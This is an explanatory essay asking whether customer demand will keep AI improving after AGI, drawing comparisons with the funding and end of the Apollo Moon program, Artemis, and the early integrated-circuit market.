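# Will commercial demand keep AI from stalling after AGI, as crewed Moon flight did after Apollo?

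## The question and the argument from commercial demand

Apollo was the United States government program that landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. President John F. Kennedy wanted to restore the standing of American technology after a run of Soviet successes in space, and the landings did that. But they also "produced no compelling reason to repeat the performance," according to Duke Today's *Apollo 11 Was an Extraordinary Accomplishment Worthy of Celebration* (2019). The space historian John Logsdon argued in Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (2011) that the program lost momentum once the United States had met Kennedy's deadline, and that Apollo was a "dead-end undertaking" for human travel beyond Earth's neighborhood. Nobody went back until April 2026, when NASA's Artemis II flew four people around the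 Moon without landing, as Drake reported in *NASA's Artemis II mission launched four astronauts to the moon* (2026). NASA plans a landing for 2028, according to Dinner's *NASA reveals Artemis 3 astronaut crew* (2026). In the Apollo pattern, a sponsor reaches a costly goal, and the activity then shrinks or stops because the goal was the reason for paying. The pattern requires an end-point goal, one that the sponsor can finish and that is worth much less the second time.

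AI companies also have a famous goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as "generally smarter than humans." *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) sets a stricter standard, at least human level in every cognitive domain. A system could do most paid work and still miss that standard by failing at something people find easy. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter's definition is still the most useful for a question about commercial demand, because it ties AGI to work that somebody already pays for.

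The question, then, is whether AI will stall once its developers reach AGI, as crewed Moon flight did after Apollo.

### The argument and its premises

The usual reason for expecting AI not to stall is that customers pay for it. Private money has largely funded the recent breakthroughs, as CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* notes, although decades of federal research laid the foundations. A February 2025 commentary in Fortune put all federal spending on AI research and development at well under $4 billion a year. Private funders also behave differently from governments. In Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), a former Apple engineer named Dienes says industry works quickly "on things that it hopes people will pay for." *Why an AI winter is mathematically impossible this time*, an anonymous web post, makes the argument most bluntly. It argues that earlier waves of AI had only hypothetical revenue,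 whereas companies now pay for working systems that "would hurt to turn off." The point is sensible, but a list of revenue sources doesn't prove that an AI winter is mathematically impossible.

People make the same argument about spaceflight. A writer in The Spectator Australia contrasts Apollo, which ended, with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose work "does not end – it compounds." But a private owner is not yet a paying customer, and Gangale (2026), in *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond*, doubts that the business case for humans in deep space is solid. The comparison is a warning against stopping at the words "private" and "commercial." Written out in full, the argument for AI needs five premises:

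1. Customers are the lasting source of money for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.
2. What customers pay will cover the full cost of developing, building and running the product, including any part that subsidies or investors cover today.
3. Customers' need does not end with the first success. They go on buying because they want the work done, again and again.
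4. Each further improvement brings in more revenue than it costs.
5. Nothing apart from money stands in the way. Developers with enough funds can keep improving their models, and no technical limit, accident, law or loss of public trust keeps them from selling the result.

If all five premises hold, people will keep using AI after AGI and developers will keep improving it. A product can stay on sale for decades even if premise 4 is false, but it will not get much better.

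Premises 1 and 2 depend on the difference between commercial demand, which is customers' willingness to pay for a product, and investors' willingness to fund a company. Talk of "the market" tends to hide this difference. Investors buy a share of profits that may come later, so they can support a product for years while its customers pay less than it costs. Annualized revenue, which scales up recent revenue (usually one month's) to a full year, measures what customers pay. Much of the investors' money goes into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power supply. High annualized revenue shows that demand exists, but not that customers pay enough to cover the full cost.

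Investors and customers can also change their minds separately. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported growing doubt in financial markets about whether revenue would ever justify the investment, and corporate projects stuck in "pilot purgatory." AI companies were meanwhile concentrating more on revenue, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a report from the think tank CNAS. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) recounts that Uber capped monthly spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, at $1,500 after employees had used up the whole 2026 budget by April. The story shows both that employees wanted the product and that their employer would pay only so much for it.

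Premise 3 distinguishes a one-time demonstration, which proves that something can be done at least once, whatever it costs and however much help it needs, from a deployed capability, which people use routinely, reliably and at a price that many users will pay. Chessen and Martell (2025) rely on this distinction in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that inventing the most advanced AI is not enough, and that the country that gains most will be the one that spreads it through schools, clinics and small businesses. They nevertheless recommend Apollo as the model, for its openness and its spin-offs, and do not dwell on how the flights ended.

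Some technologies cross the gap with the help of an anchor customer. This is a large early buyer, often a government, whose orders sustain the technology until other buyers arrive. A technology that starts on public money can therefore satisfy premise 1 later. It can also stay dependent on its first buyer, and the two cases look much the same early on.

### When a sponsor pays for the next step

A simple rule lies behind the argument. A sponsor, whether a government or a company, pays for the next step while the step's expected value exceeds its cost. If the step succeeds with probability *p*, is worth *V* to the sponsor when it succeeds, and costs *C* either way, the sponsor pays when

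*p* × *V* > *C*.

*V* is the value to whoever pays, and it counts only what the step adds compared with not taking it.

Suppose a government wants to land a crew on the Moon before a rival does. Being first is worth $100 billion to it, the program costs $60 billion, and the chance of success is 80 percent. The expected value is $80 billion, so the government funds the program. After the landing, the rockets and launch pads already exist, and another flight costs only $5 billion. But that flight wins no race, and its science and publicity are worth only $2 billion, even if it is certain to succeed. The government stops the flights, although each costs a twelfth as much as the original program, because the value of success has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was.

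For a product, *V* is the added revenue from the next improvement. The table shows *V* for an invented company that sells a software assistant. The figures are five-year revenue minus the cost of running the software, on the assumption that every version is certain to work.

| Version | Cost to develop | Added revenue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $6 billion | Build |
| 2 | $4 billion | $9 billion | Build |
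| 3 | $8 billion | $10 billion | Build |
| 4 | $16 billion | $7 billion | Do not build |

The company stops developing the product after version 3 but keeps selling it, and earns $25 billion every five years as long as its market holds. Version 3 is good enough for most customers, and too few would pay extra for version 4 to cover its cost. So a product with millions of satisfied buyers can stop improving under the same rule that ended the Moon flights.

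Competition can make version 4 worth building. If a rival is about to release its own version 4, and the company would lose $12 billion of existing revenue by not building, then building is worth 7 + 12 = $19 billion. That exceeds the $16 billion cost, so the company builds, mostly to protect its existing revenue. Premise 4 therefore depends on rivals as well as customers, and it weakens if rivals drop out or face the same rising costs.

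The "good enough" argument has supporters in AI. Obegi (2026) compares the models to a brick that is good enough, with the value moving to whoever builds with it. He also thought that the models' intelligence had plateaued, but their progress since then has made that claim out of date. The commercial half of his argument requires only that customers stop paying extra for better models, even if the models keep improving.

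### Four outcomes that "stagnation" blurs

A forecast that AI will "stagnate" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the others.

In a plateau, capability stops improving, or improves far more slowly, while existing uses continue. The invented software company ends in a plateau. In a retreat, someone withdraws, abandons or loses a capability, as the invented government does with its Moon flights. The difference is large for customers, who still have the product after a plateau.

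In a financial crash, investors lose heavily and companies fail, but people keep using the technology. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that speculative money pays for a new technology's first infrastructure, overshoots, and has historically ended in a crash. Fortune's *The AI bubble will pop. Intelligence won't* (2025) expects roughly this for AI, with some companies collapsing as others did after the dot-com boom. The blogger Fenollosa thinks a burst bubble would bring at worst an "AI autumn," because models and hardware have value of their own. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital warns in *AI in 2026* that today's data-center spending may prove outdated, but it expects no delay in adoption. A crash can still lead to a plateau if the companies that failed were the ones paying for better models.

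In the last outcome, use grows but capability does not improve. At a panel with the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a speaker said that even with no technical progress there were "so many use cases" left to build (Tech Brew, 2024). Revenue could then rise for years as use grew, so rising revenue would not prove that capability was still improving.

The older term "AI winter" mixes several of these together. It refers to the periods when enthusiasm for AI faded and investment fell. *Why an AI winter is mathematically impossible this time* defines the term more narrowly, as funding cuts of more than 80 percent that last for years, with companies closing their AI divisions and researchers leaving. It explicitly excludes market corrections and plateaus. Under that definition, twenty years could pass without a better model and still not count as an AI winter.

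### Will the money keep coming?

In 2020 people pictured a state as the sponsor of AGI. Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI had become a matter of resources. They described research problems as having a "surface area," meaning how easily many people can work on the parts at once. When the basic theory is missing, extra money helps little, and a government that had poured its wealth into nuclear physics in 1932 would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Once scientists have answered every scientific question, success depends purely on resources. Levin and Maas called an earlier stage the runway, when a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years. They compared such an effort to Apollo and the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the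 2020 economy. They judged that private funders effectively could not afford an effort on that scale, and no AI lab then had even multibillion-dollar yearly funding.

The argument from commercial demand exists because companies and their investors, rather than a state, are sponsoring the development of AGI. If a state had been the only sponsor and had been racing a rival to a set goal, the effort would have looked much like Apollo.

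Those who expect funding to continue think the returns are too large to give up. *AI Is a Big Bang, Not a Bubble*, in Wharton Magazine, calls them "almost unfathomable" because AI would do for the whole economy what industrialization did for manual labor. Under the decision rule, even a doubter might pay. Suppose version 4 in the table also had a 5 percent chance of becoming a system worth $400 billion to the company. That chance would add $20 billion to the expected value and reverse the decision. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful across countless fields, so completing any one task would not end the need for it. If private money ran out, governments might take over the funding. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Finance and AI timelines* expects that fear of losing the race would lead both the United States and China to use public funds.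 The work would then continue, but it would depend on government funding, as Apollo did.

The opposite view is that funders will withdraw because AI isn't worth the cost. A June 2025 post on the Codemanship blog, *Will The Money People Pull The Plug On The A.I. "Space Race"?*, compares frontier models such as OpenAI's o1 to the Moon landings in scale and cost. The writer recalls that people once believed Moon cities were only years away, until "the money people" looked at the balance sheet and said "Nah. Not worth it." On this view, generative AI depends on investors and governments far more than ride-sharing apps ever did, and no use comes close to justifying its cost. Even existing models might not remain useful, the writer argues, because somebody has to pay to host them, and they become outdated unless they are retrained. Programmers, for example, would be stuck with an old version of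 Python forever. AI could therefore become less useful after progress stops.

That post's claims that language models were becoming less reliable and that AGI was drifting generations away have aged badly. Eighteen months later, the models were far more capable and funders had not stopped paying for them. The post's point about cost still holds because it concerns premise 2, and better models do not settle whether customers will pay the full cost of making them.

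The optimists' argument also has a gap, because "unfathomable" returns go to the economy as a whole, while *V* in the rule is only what the payer can collect. If several companies sell similar systems, competition pushes prices down and much of the gain goes to customers. The 5 percent chance of a $400 billion prize also gives investors a reason to pay only until somebody wins it. An investor who is paying mainly to reach AGI has an end-point goal, however many customers the product has. After AGI, the next model has to justify its cost by what it adds.

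## Apollo: a goal that could be finished

Apollo had an end-point goal because President Kennedy sought one. His predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had declined to compete with the Soviet Union for prestige in space. On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and within days an invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked for a space program that promised "dramatic results in which we could win," according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun assured Vice President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviets would not have a rocket able to send a crew to the Moon, according to *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008). A Moon landing would be dramatic, and the Soviet lead in space mattered less for it.

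On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the end of the decade. The United States then had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. The goal specified a place, a safe return and a date, so anyone could tell whether the country had reached it. It did not include a base, a second landing or any use for the Moon, so one crew could complete it.

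The deadline also shaped what NASA built. Logsdon explains in Issues in Science and Technology that NASA had to choose whatever gave it the best chance of landing on time, so it built the giant Saturn V rocket and a lander designed only for landing on the Moon. He judges that neither suited any space program that politicians would have paid for later.

### What Kennedy told Webb

On November 21, 1962, Kennedy secretly recorded a meeting with NASA's administrator, James Webb, about whether an extra $400 million or so would keep the Moon landing on schedule. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day prepared from the tape, Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority. Webb said it was only one of its top priorities, and Kennedy corrected him: "This is, whether we like it or not, in a sense a race." He said that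 coming second by six months would be very serious, while weather and communications satellites could wait.

Webb wanted a broader aim, "preeminence in space," meaning a general lead in rockets, science and engineering. Kennedy answered that the United States had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it. He complained that Stanford had a $125 million particle accelerator, supposedly the best in the world, and "nobody knows anything about it." He thought only beating the Soviets justified the Moon program's huge cost, because "I'm not that interested in space." Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* places this much-quoted line in a dispute about how space science should rank against the landing. Kennedy was willing to pay "reasonable amounts" for the science, spread over five or ten years.

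Webb warned that putting the landing above everything else would lose the support of "the brainy people in industry and in the universities." Kennedy replied that "they're not going to pay the kind of money" the government was paying, and nobody in the room disputed it.

Webb set out his case in a letter nine days later, and "preeminence in space" became the agency's watchword, according to NASA. That aim was open-ended, since a country can always extend its lead. But Kennedy had asked for the money to win a race, and he worried about how it would look. In September 1963 he told Webb that without a military use the program "does look like a stunt," according to a recording released by the JFK Library (2011). He had suggested a joint Moon mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961, and he proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963. Kennedy made these offers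 as part of his Cold War diplomacy, though someone who wanted the Moon for its own sake might have made them too.

### The rise and fall of the money

The table shows how quickly Congress funded the race and how early the funding fell. NASA's outlays, the money it paid out, come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The Apollo figures are the yearly funding that Gisler and Sornette compiled from NASA's chronology of the program. The last column, Apollo's funding divided by total federal outlays, is approximate because agencies often spend money a year or more after Congress grants it.

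| Fiscal year | NASA outlays ($ million) | NASA share of federal outlays | Apollo funding ($ million) | Apollo share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,257 | 1.2% | 160 | 0.1% |
| 1963 | 2,552 | 2.3% | 617 | 0.6% |
| 1964 | 4,171 | 3.5% | 2,273 | 1.9% |
| 1965 | 5,092 | 4.3% | 2,615 | 2.2% |
| 1966 | 5,933 | 4.4% | 2,967 | 2.2% |
| 1967 | 5,425 | 3.4% | 2,916 | 1.9% |
| 1968 | 4,722 | 2.7% | 2,556 | 1.4% |
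| 1969 | 4,251 | 2.3% | 2,025 | 1.1% |
| 1970 | 3,752 | 1.9% | 1,686 | 0.9% |
| 1971 | 3,382 | 1.6% | 914 | 0.4% |
| 1972 | 3,423 | 1.5% | 601 | 0.3% |

Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the first month of fiscal 1970. By fiscal 1969, NASA's spending had already fallen 28 percent from its peak, and Apollo's funding had fallen by almost a third. Congress's appropriations to NASA had peaked even earlier, at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*.

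The table also settles a disagreement about how much of the federal budget went to the Moon. NASA's share peaked at 4.4 percent. Moon Hoax Debunked's *The true cost of Apollo* (2017) gives the peak as 2.2 percent, but that is Apollo's share. Smithsonian magazine's *What Apollo was…and wasn't* says Apollo alone took almost 7 percent, which cannot be right, because 7 percent of the 1966 budget was $9.4 billion, nearly 60 percent more than NASA's total spending. A broader definition of the Moon program raises the 2.2 percent somewhat. In an interview in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, remembered a little over $4 billion of NASA's $6 billion going to the landing in the peak year, which would be about 3 percent of the federal budget.

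The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022), a figure within 1.5 percent of the official estimate. That is $309 billion in 2025 dollars on NASA's price index for aerospace projects, or about $189 billion on the consumer price index, according to BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* The higher figure is closer to what the same work would cost today, and the lower one to what taxpayers gave up. At its peak the program employed 400,000 people and drew on 20,000 companies. Most of those people worked outside NASA, which had nearly 35,000 civil servants in 1964.

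Large engineering projects cost most while engineers are designing and building the equipment, so an early fall in spending does not by itself show that the sponsor has lost interest. Schultze recalled that spending turned down because the big equipment "had already been ordered and built." Congress's cuts to the next program are better evidence of lost interest. In fiscal 1968, Congress cut the request for Apollo by 2 percent. It cut Apollo Applications, which was to reuse the Apollo hardware in Earth orbit, by 31 percent and eliminated studies of advanced missions, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history. Figures in another NASA history, Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, imply a 44 percent cut to Apollo Applications. By either figure, Congress protected the landing and gave up much of what was supposed to follow it, almost two years before anyone had walked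 on the Moon.

### The polls and the canceled flights

Support for Apollo in polls depended on the question, and many people evidently liked the idea of a Moon landing more than paying for it. In 1964, according to Gisler and Sornette, between 64 and 69 percent of Americans favored landing an American on the Moon, and 78 percent wanted to keep the program's pace or speed it up. By the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and only 16 percent wanted to increase it. Over the next three and a half years, the share who wanted cuts rose to 40 percent. Neufeld (2023) reports in *Back to the Moon ... to stay?* that the historian Roger Launius found only two polls in the 1960s in which a majority favored spending billions on Apollo. Both majorities were slight, and one of the polls was taken at the time of the first landing.

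Support fell soon after the landing. In the summer of 1969, 53 percent of Americans opposed sending people to Mars. When Apollo 12 flew that November, a man in Tennessee called it "old hat." By 1973, foreign aid was the only use of public money less popular than space exploration.

NASA had planned nine more flights after Apollo 11, Apollo 12 through 20. By March 1970 it had dropped Apollo 20 for lack of money, and in September, after further cuts that took $50 million from Apollo, it canceled Apollo 18 and 19. President Richard Nixon's administration also seriously discussed canceling the last two flights, but they went ahead, and Apollo 17 ended the program in December 1972. NASA wrote in its 1973 budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and that it needed no money for Apollo in fiscal 1974.

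### Who would have paid for one more landing?

Each landing cost more than $400 million, according to Neufeld. That was under 2 percent of the program's total cost. In today's money, it is very roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, depending on the price index. The extra cost of flying Apollo 18 or 19 would probably have been lower, because NASA had already paid for much of the equipment. But the $50 million cut of September 1970 understates that extra cost, because the cut covered only one year.

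The government could easily have afforded $400 million, which was less than a fifth of one percent of federal spending in 1972, but it is hard to name a buyer who wanted another landing that much. Scientists had the best reason to want one, because the later flights brought back samples and data that transformed the understanding of the early solar system. But the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, spent $567 million in fiscal 1972, and one landing would have taken about 70 percent of that. Many lunar scientists were also asking for fewer flights a year, so that they would have time to study the rocks from one flight before the next. The Air Force had decided that its interests lay closer to Earth. The aerospace companies wanted more flights because they would be paid for them.

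Schultze, who was skeptical of sending people into space, came to think of Apollo as "a great entertainment" at a reasonable tax per person. About 600 million people followed the first landing, so a $400 million flight would have cost them 67 cents each. But NASA had no way to charge them, and the audience was losing interest by the second landing.

That left the government, which could now gain prestige for less money. In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, a senior budget official, warned that if the country had no astronauts in space, people would conclude "that our best years are behind us." His memo helped save human spaceflight, and Nixon approved the space shuttle. Without returning to the Moon, the shuttle would keep Americans in orbit, create jobs in California before an election and, NASA promised, sharply lower the cost of launches.

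### Was Apollo a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette explain the abrupt end differently. They call Apollo a "societal bubble," a period when collective over-enthusiasm leads people to spend more money and take more risks than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. In their account, a small group of advocates starts the process, and powerful politicians take it up. Others see the politicians' confidence and follow, and the growing commitment makes the risks seem smaller. The bubble ends when the enthusiasm runs out. They also propose a "pro-bubble" hypothesis, that societies are usually too cautious to attempt great innovations and that bubbles get them to try.

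Some of the evidence fits the view that Apollo was something like a bubble. Its funding and the public's enthusiasm both rose quickly and then fell. Johnson and Webb promoted the program with broad promises of prosperity and new technology, although some economists disagreed. People also took extraordinary personal risks. John Stapp, an Air Force researcher, strapped himself into a rocket sled and endured 40 times the force of gravity to find out what a body could survive. In 1969, many people expected permanent bases on the Moon and Mars by 2000.

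But the politicians who paid for Apollo were less carried away than the theory requires. Congress cut NASA's budget request by 10 percent in 1963, and Kennedy ordered three major reviews of the program that year. Cancellation was an option in the last review. Johnson later wrote that the money "was not always easy to obtain" and that supporters had to justify it every year. Buyers in a financial bubble also expect returns that never arrive, whereas Kennedy was right in his main expectation, that the United States could reach the Moon first.

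The evidence on risk is weak for another reason. Gisler and Sornette quote shuttle-era astronauts alongside those of the 1960s, and concede that their attitudes were much the same. If people accepted such risks when there was no bubble, their courage is not evidence that Apollo was one. The polling evidence is also weak. When a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget, Gisler and Sornette counted the other 66 percent as "positive," including people who had no opinion. They then compared that figure with answers to the earlier question about whether people favored a landing. They also put NASA's fiscal 1966 budget at $4.5 billion, when the official figure was nearly $5.2 billion, so they overstate Apollo's share of it.

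Gisler and Sornette also doubt that rivalry with the Soviets was the main cause, because the Cold War outlasted Apollo. But Kennedy had asked the United States to win one race, which it could do without ending the rivalry.

Their view of Apollo's legacy differs from Logsdon's mainly because they consider society as a whole, where discoveries and inventions may eventually repay the cost. When Logsdon calls Apollo a dead end, he is asking whether it helped people travel farther into space, and he concludes that its effect on the American space program was on balance negative. The Saturn V had no buyers besides NASA, unlike the computer chips NASA bought for its spacecraft, and it soon became a museum exhibit. Logsdon writes that the country "basically started over" with the shuttle. Both views can be right, but Logsdon's bears more directly on stalling, because a technology can stall even if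 it has valuable spin-offs.

### How much the end point explains

Smithsonian magazine gives the prestige explanation in its simplest form: "after you win a battle, you don't keep fighting it." But NASA also faced other pressures at the time. Between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1969, as the United States fought in Vietnam, annual military spending rose by $32 billion. Spending by the agencies that now make up the Department of Health and Human Services more than tripled as Johnson's Great Society programs began. In 1967 Johnson asked for a tax increase to pay for the war, and Congress demanded spending cuts in return. Schultze sought about $2.5 billion in cuts and proposed taking around $350 million from the space budget. A fire that killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967 had also damaged confidence in NASA.

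Budget pressure was only part of the explanation, because the landing did not suffer along with everything else. The goal protected Apollo's funding until NASA reached it. Schultze twice suggested letting the landing slip into the 1970s, and Johnson refused both times, although he accepted some cuts. Schultze recalled that getting to the Moon "was in concrete." According to *Moonport*, Apollo lost its immunity to cuts only after the first landing.

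NASA's share of federal spending did not recover as the Vietnam War wound down. Military spending fell from 44 percent of federal outlays in fiscal 1969 to 30.5 percent in fiscal 1973, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office. NASA's share fell from 2.3 to 1.3 percent over the same years and was below 1 percent in the mid-1980s. Social programs kept growing and absorbed much of the difference, so this is not a clean test of whether the war had held back Moon funding. But nobody in power made another Moon landing a priority when the pressure from the war eased.

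*Moonport* identifies the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union as another cause, and probably the biggest. By 1969 Americans had less reason to spend whatever it took to beat a country they were starting to work with. This could have weakened Apollo even if the landing had come years later, so the program's end depended on the sponsor's reason for paying as well as on reaching the goal. Budget pressure largely explains when the cuts came, but Apollo's fixed end point explains why the cuts spared the landing for so long and why so little of the program survived after it succeeded.

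### Artemis

Two presidents tried to restart human travel beyond Earth orbit and failed. George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon and going on to Mars in 1989, but the plan was effectively dead within months, after NASA estimated that bases in both places would cost half a trillion dollars. George W. Bush tried again in 2004 with little new money, and Barack Obama canceled the resulting program in 2010. Senators from states with NASA centers and contractors then forced Obama to accept a large new rocket with no clear destination, which critics called the "Senate Launch System." That rocket and the Orion spacecraft, which survived the cancellation, became the basis of Artemis.

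In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) reports that NASA has spent an average of about $6 billion a year on Artemis since 2017, compared with a peak of about $42 billion a year for Apollo in today's money. He expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, a little over a third of what Apollo cost up to Apollo 11. NASA also lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, but the program still flew Artemis II around the Moon.

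An activity can continue for decades without commercial demand if enough people earn a living from it and have representatives in Congress. But this support does not reliably produce progress. The same coalition kept the shuttle flying at public expense for 30 years, although the shuttle never left low Earth orbit or delivered the cheap, frequent launches that NASA had promised.

Neufeld expects Artemis to last at least into the 2030s because of support in Congress, the status that astronauts give a great power, and competition with China, which has talked of landing its own astronauts around 2030. He thinks a Chinese landing would make Artemis more likely to endure. That may be true for some years, but competition is the least dependable of these reasons, because a race to land before China also has an end point.

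## Chips, satellites and reusable rockets: what found paying customers

Crewed Moon flight stopped in 1972, but other technologies that governments bought in the 1960s kept growing. Computer chips and communications satellites found private customers within a few years, while reusable rockets took about four decades longer. All three depended at some point on a government as anchor customer, as Apollo did throughout, so the difference must lie in what happened after the government started buying.

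### Why Apollo and Minuteman needed chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments devised one in 1958, with its parts wired together by hand. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to connect the parts with a metal pattern laid over the surface, and Fairchild began selling chips in 1961. These early chips were slow, replaced only a handful of parts each, and cost many times as much as separate transistors that did the same job, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Makers of office computers had little reason to pay more for chips because their machines could be bigger, but designers of missiles and spacecraft needed to save weight.

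The Air Force also worried about breakdowns. Its B-58 bomber carried twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, and every added part and connection could fail. In 1962, engineers needed to give the Minuteman II nuclear missile a longer range without reducing its payload. According to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (2018), a mid-1960s report since republished online, they could either develop a new propulsion system, a large program in itself, or make the guidance electronics lighter. They chose lighter electronics, and Minuteman II became the first major weapon to use chips.

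Apollo's guidance computer had to fit into two cubic feet. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes an early working model, built with transistors and magnetic cores, that filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets. Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a colleague in 1962 to buy a lot of Fairchild's chips and "see if they are real." The colleague found that a computer made with them would run 2.5 times as fast and be much smaller and lighter. NASA approved the switch to chips that December.

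Opposition followed quickly, according to Hall's *Integrated Circuits in the Apollo Guidance Computer*. An engineer at Raytheon, the company that was to manufacture the computer, showed that the chips would not work under worst-case conditions. Statisticians then calculated that the computer would fail too often. Hall's team used a single type of logic chip throughout, which let them test it in very large numbers. Even so, the doubts faded only after computers in the field had run for long periods without failing. A commercial buyer with a cheaper alternative would probably not have waited for that evidence.

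### Who bought the first chips?

The economist John Tilton compiled the most widely used figures on early chip sales, and *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) relies on them. The table shows Tilton's figures, along with other buyers' purchases, calculated by subtraction. The government's share for the first three years is Tilton's estimate.

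| Year | Total US chip sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Civilian buyers overtook the government in 1967 on these figures. Another series that Mowery reproduces puts the government's share at 55 percent in 1965, so the crossover may have come a year or so earlier. The government's purchases rose every year, but its share fell because other buyers' purchases rose faster.

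Sources differ on the popular claim that Apollo alone bought 60 percent of all chips. Laws applies the figure to American production in 1963. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), citing a television documentary, dates it to the mid-1960s. According to a page published by NASA, MIT was using about 60 percent of the world's available chips by 1963.

Apollo can't have bought 60 percent of chips in the mid-1960s, at least in money terms. Minuteman II had overtaken it as the largest buyer by 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, and the whole government bought 72 percent of chips that year, so Apollo's share must have been below 36 percent. Even for 1963, the 60 percent figure is hard to reconcile with sales. It would mean Apollo spent $9.6 million that year, but the first generation of Apollo computers used nearly 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4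 million to $6 million in total, and the deliveries probably took more than a year. Test equipment may account for some of the gap. It is safer to say that Apollo was the largest single buyer in 1963 and that the government as a whole bought nearly all the chips.

### The sales-and-cost loop

Chips became cheaper partly because growing sales gave manufacturers the money and practice to improve production. Lower prices then brought in more buyers.

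Manufacturers make many chips at once on a thin slice of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share that work. In 1963, Fairchild's yield was good enough for small orders but not for the quantities it had to deliver for Apollo. One step damaged the silicon by keeping it in a furnace for about 20 hours. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested growing layers of silicon on the wafer instead, a method already used for transistors. Yields rose more than 25-fold, according to Laws. A wafer that had produced two working chips could now produce 50 for roughly the same processing cost.

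Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that each doubling of total past output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent. If the first chips cost *C*, and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction *r*, then after *n* doublings a chip costs

*C* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* at 25 percent, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in output, bring a $30 chip down to about $1.70.

Lower costs keep the loop going only if customers buy more in response. After a 25 percent price cut, a manufacturer must sell a third more chips to take in as much money as before. According to the Air Force report, quarterly sales stayed fairly steady in 1964 although manufacturers shipped four times as many units, because the average price was falling so fast. In the longer run, purchases grew enough that total sales rose from $4 million in 1962 to $312 million in 1968, even though the price of a chip collapsed.

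Apollo sometimes gets too much credit for the collapse in chip prices. The historian of technology Thomas Haigh (2019) writes in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* that the program's demand was enough to bring the price of a chip from around $1,000 down to $20 or so. Hall's laboratory agreed to pay Texas Instruments that $1,000 in 1959 for each of 64 custom circuits, which workers had to make by hand. In 1962 Fairchild charged $43.50 each for its first order of 100 and delivered them within days. Most of the fall therefore came before Apollo had bought in quantity, and Noyce's better way of making chips is the likelier cause. Apollo's orders had more to do with the later price drops. By November 1965 a simple Fairchild chip cost 99 cents, according to RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry*. FedTech quotes a longer series in which the price of a chip fell from $32 in 1961 to $1.25 in 1971.

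Government purchases seem to have mattered more than government research grants. In 1959 new companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received 22 percent of federal research contracts for semiconductors, the materials used to make transistors and chips, but accounted for 63 percent of the industry's sales. The military paid for little of Kilby's work, but Mowery compares the prospect of a large military order to a prize, which persuaded Texas Instruments to invest its own money. The military also insisted that a second company be able to make each chip in case the first fell behind, so suppliers had to share designs and methods with competitors, and the knowledge spread.

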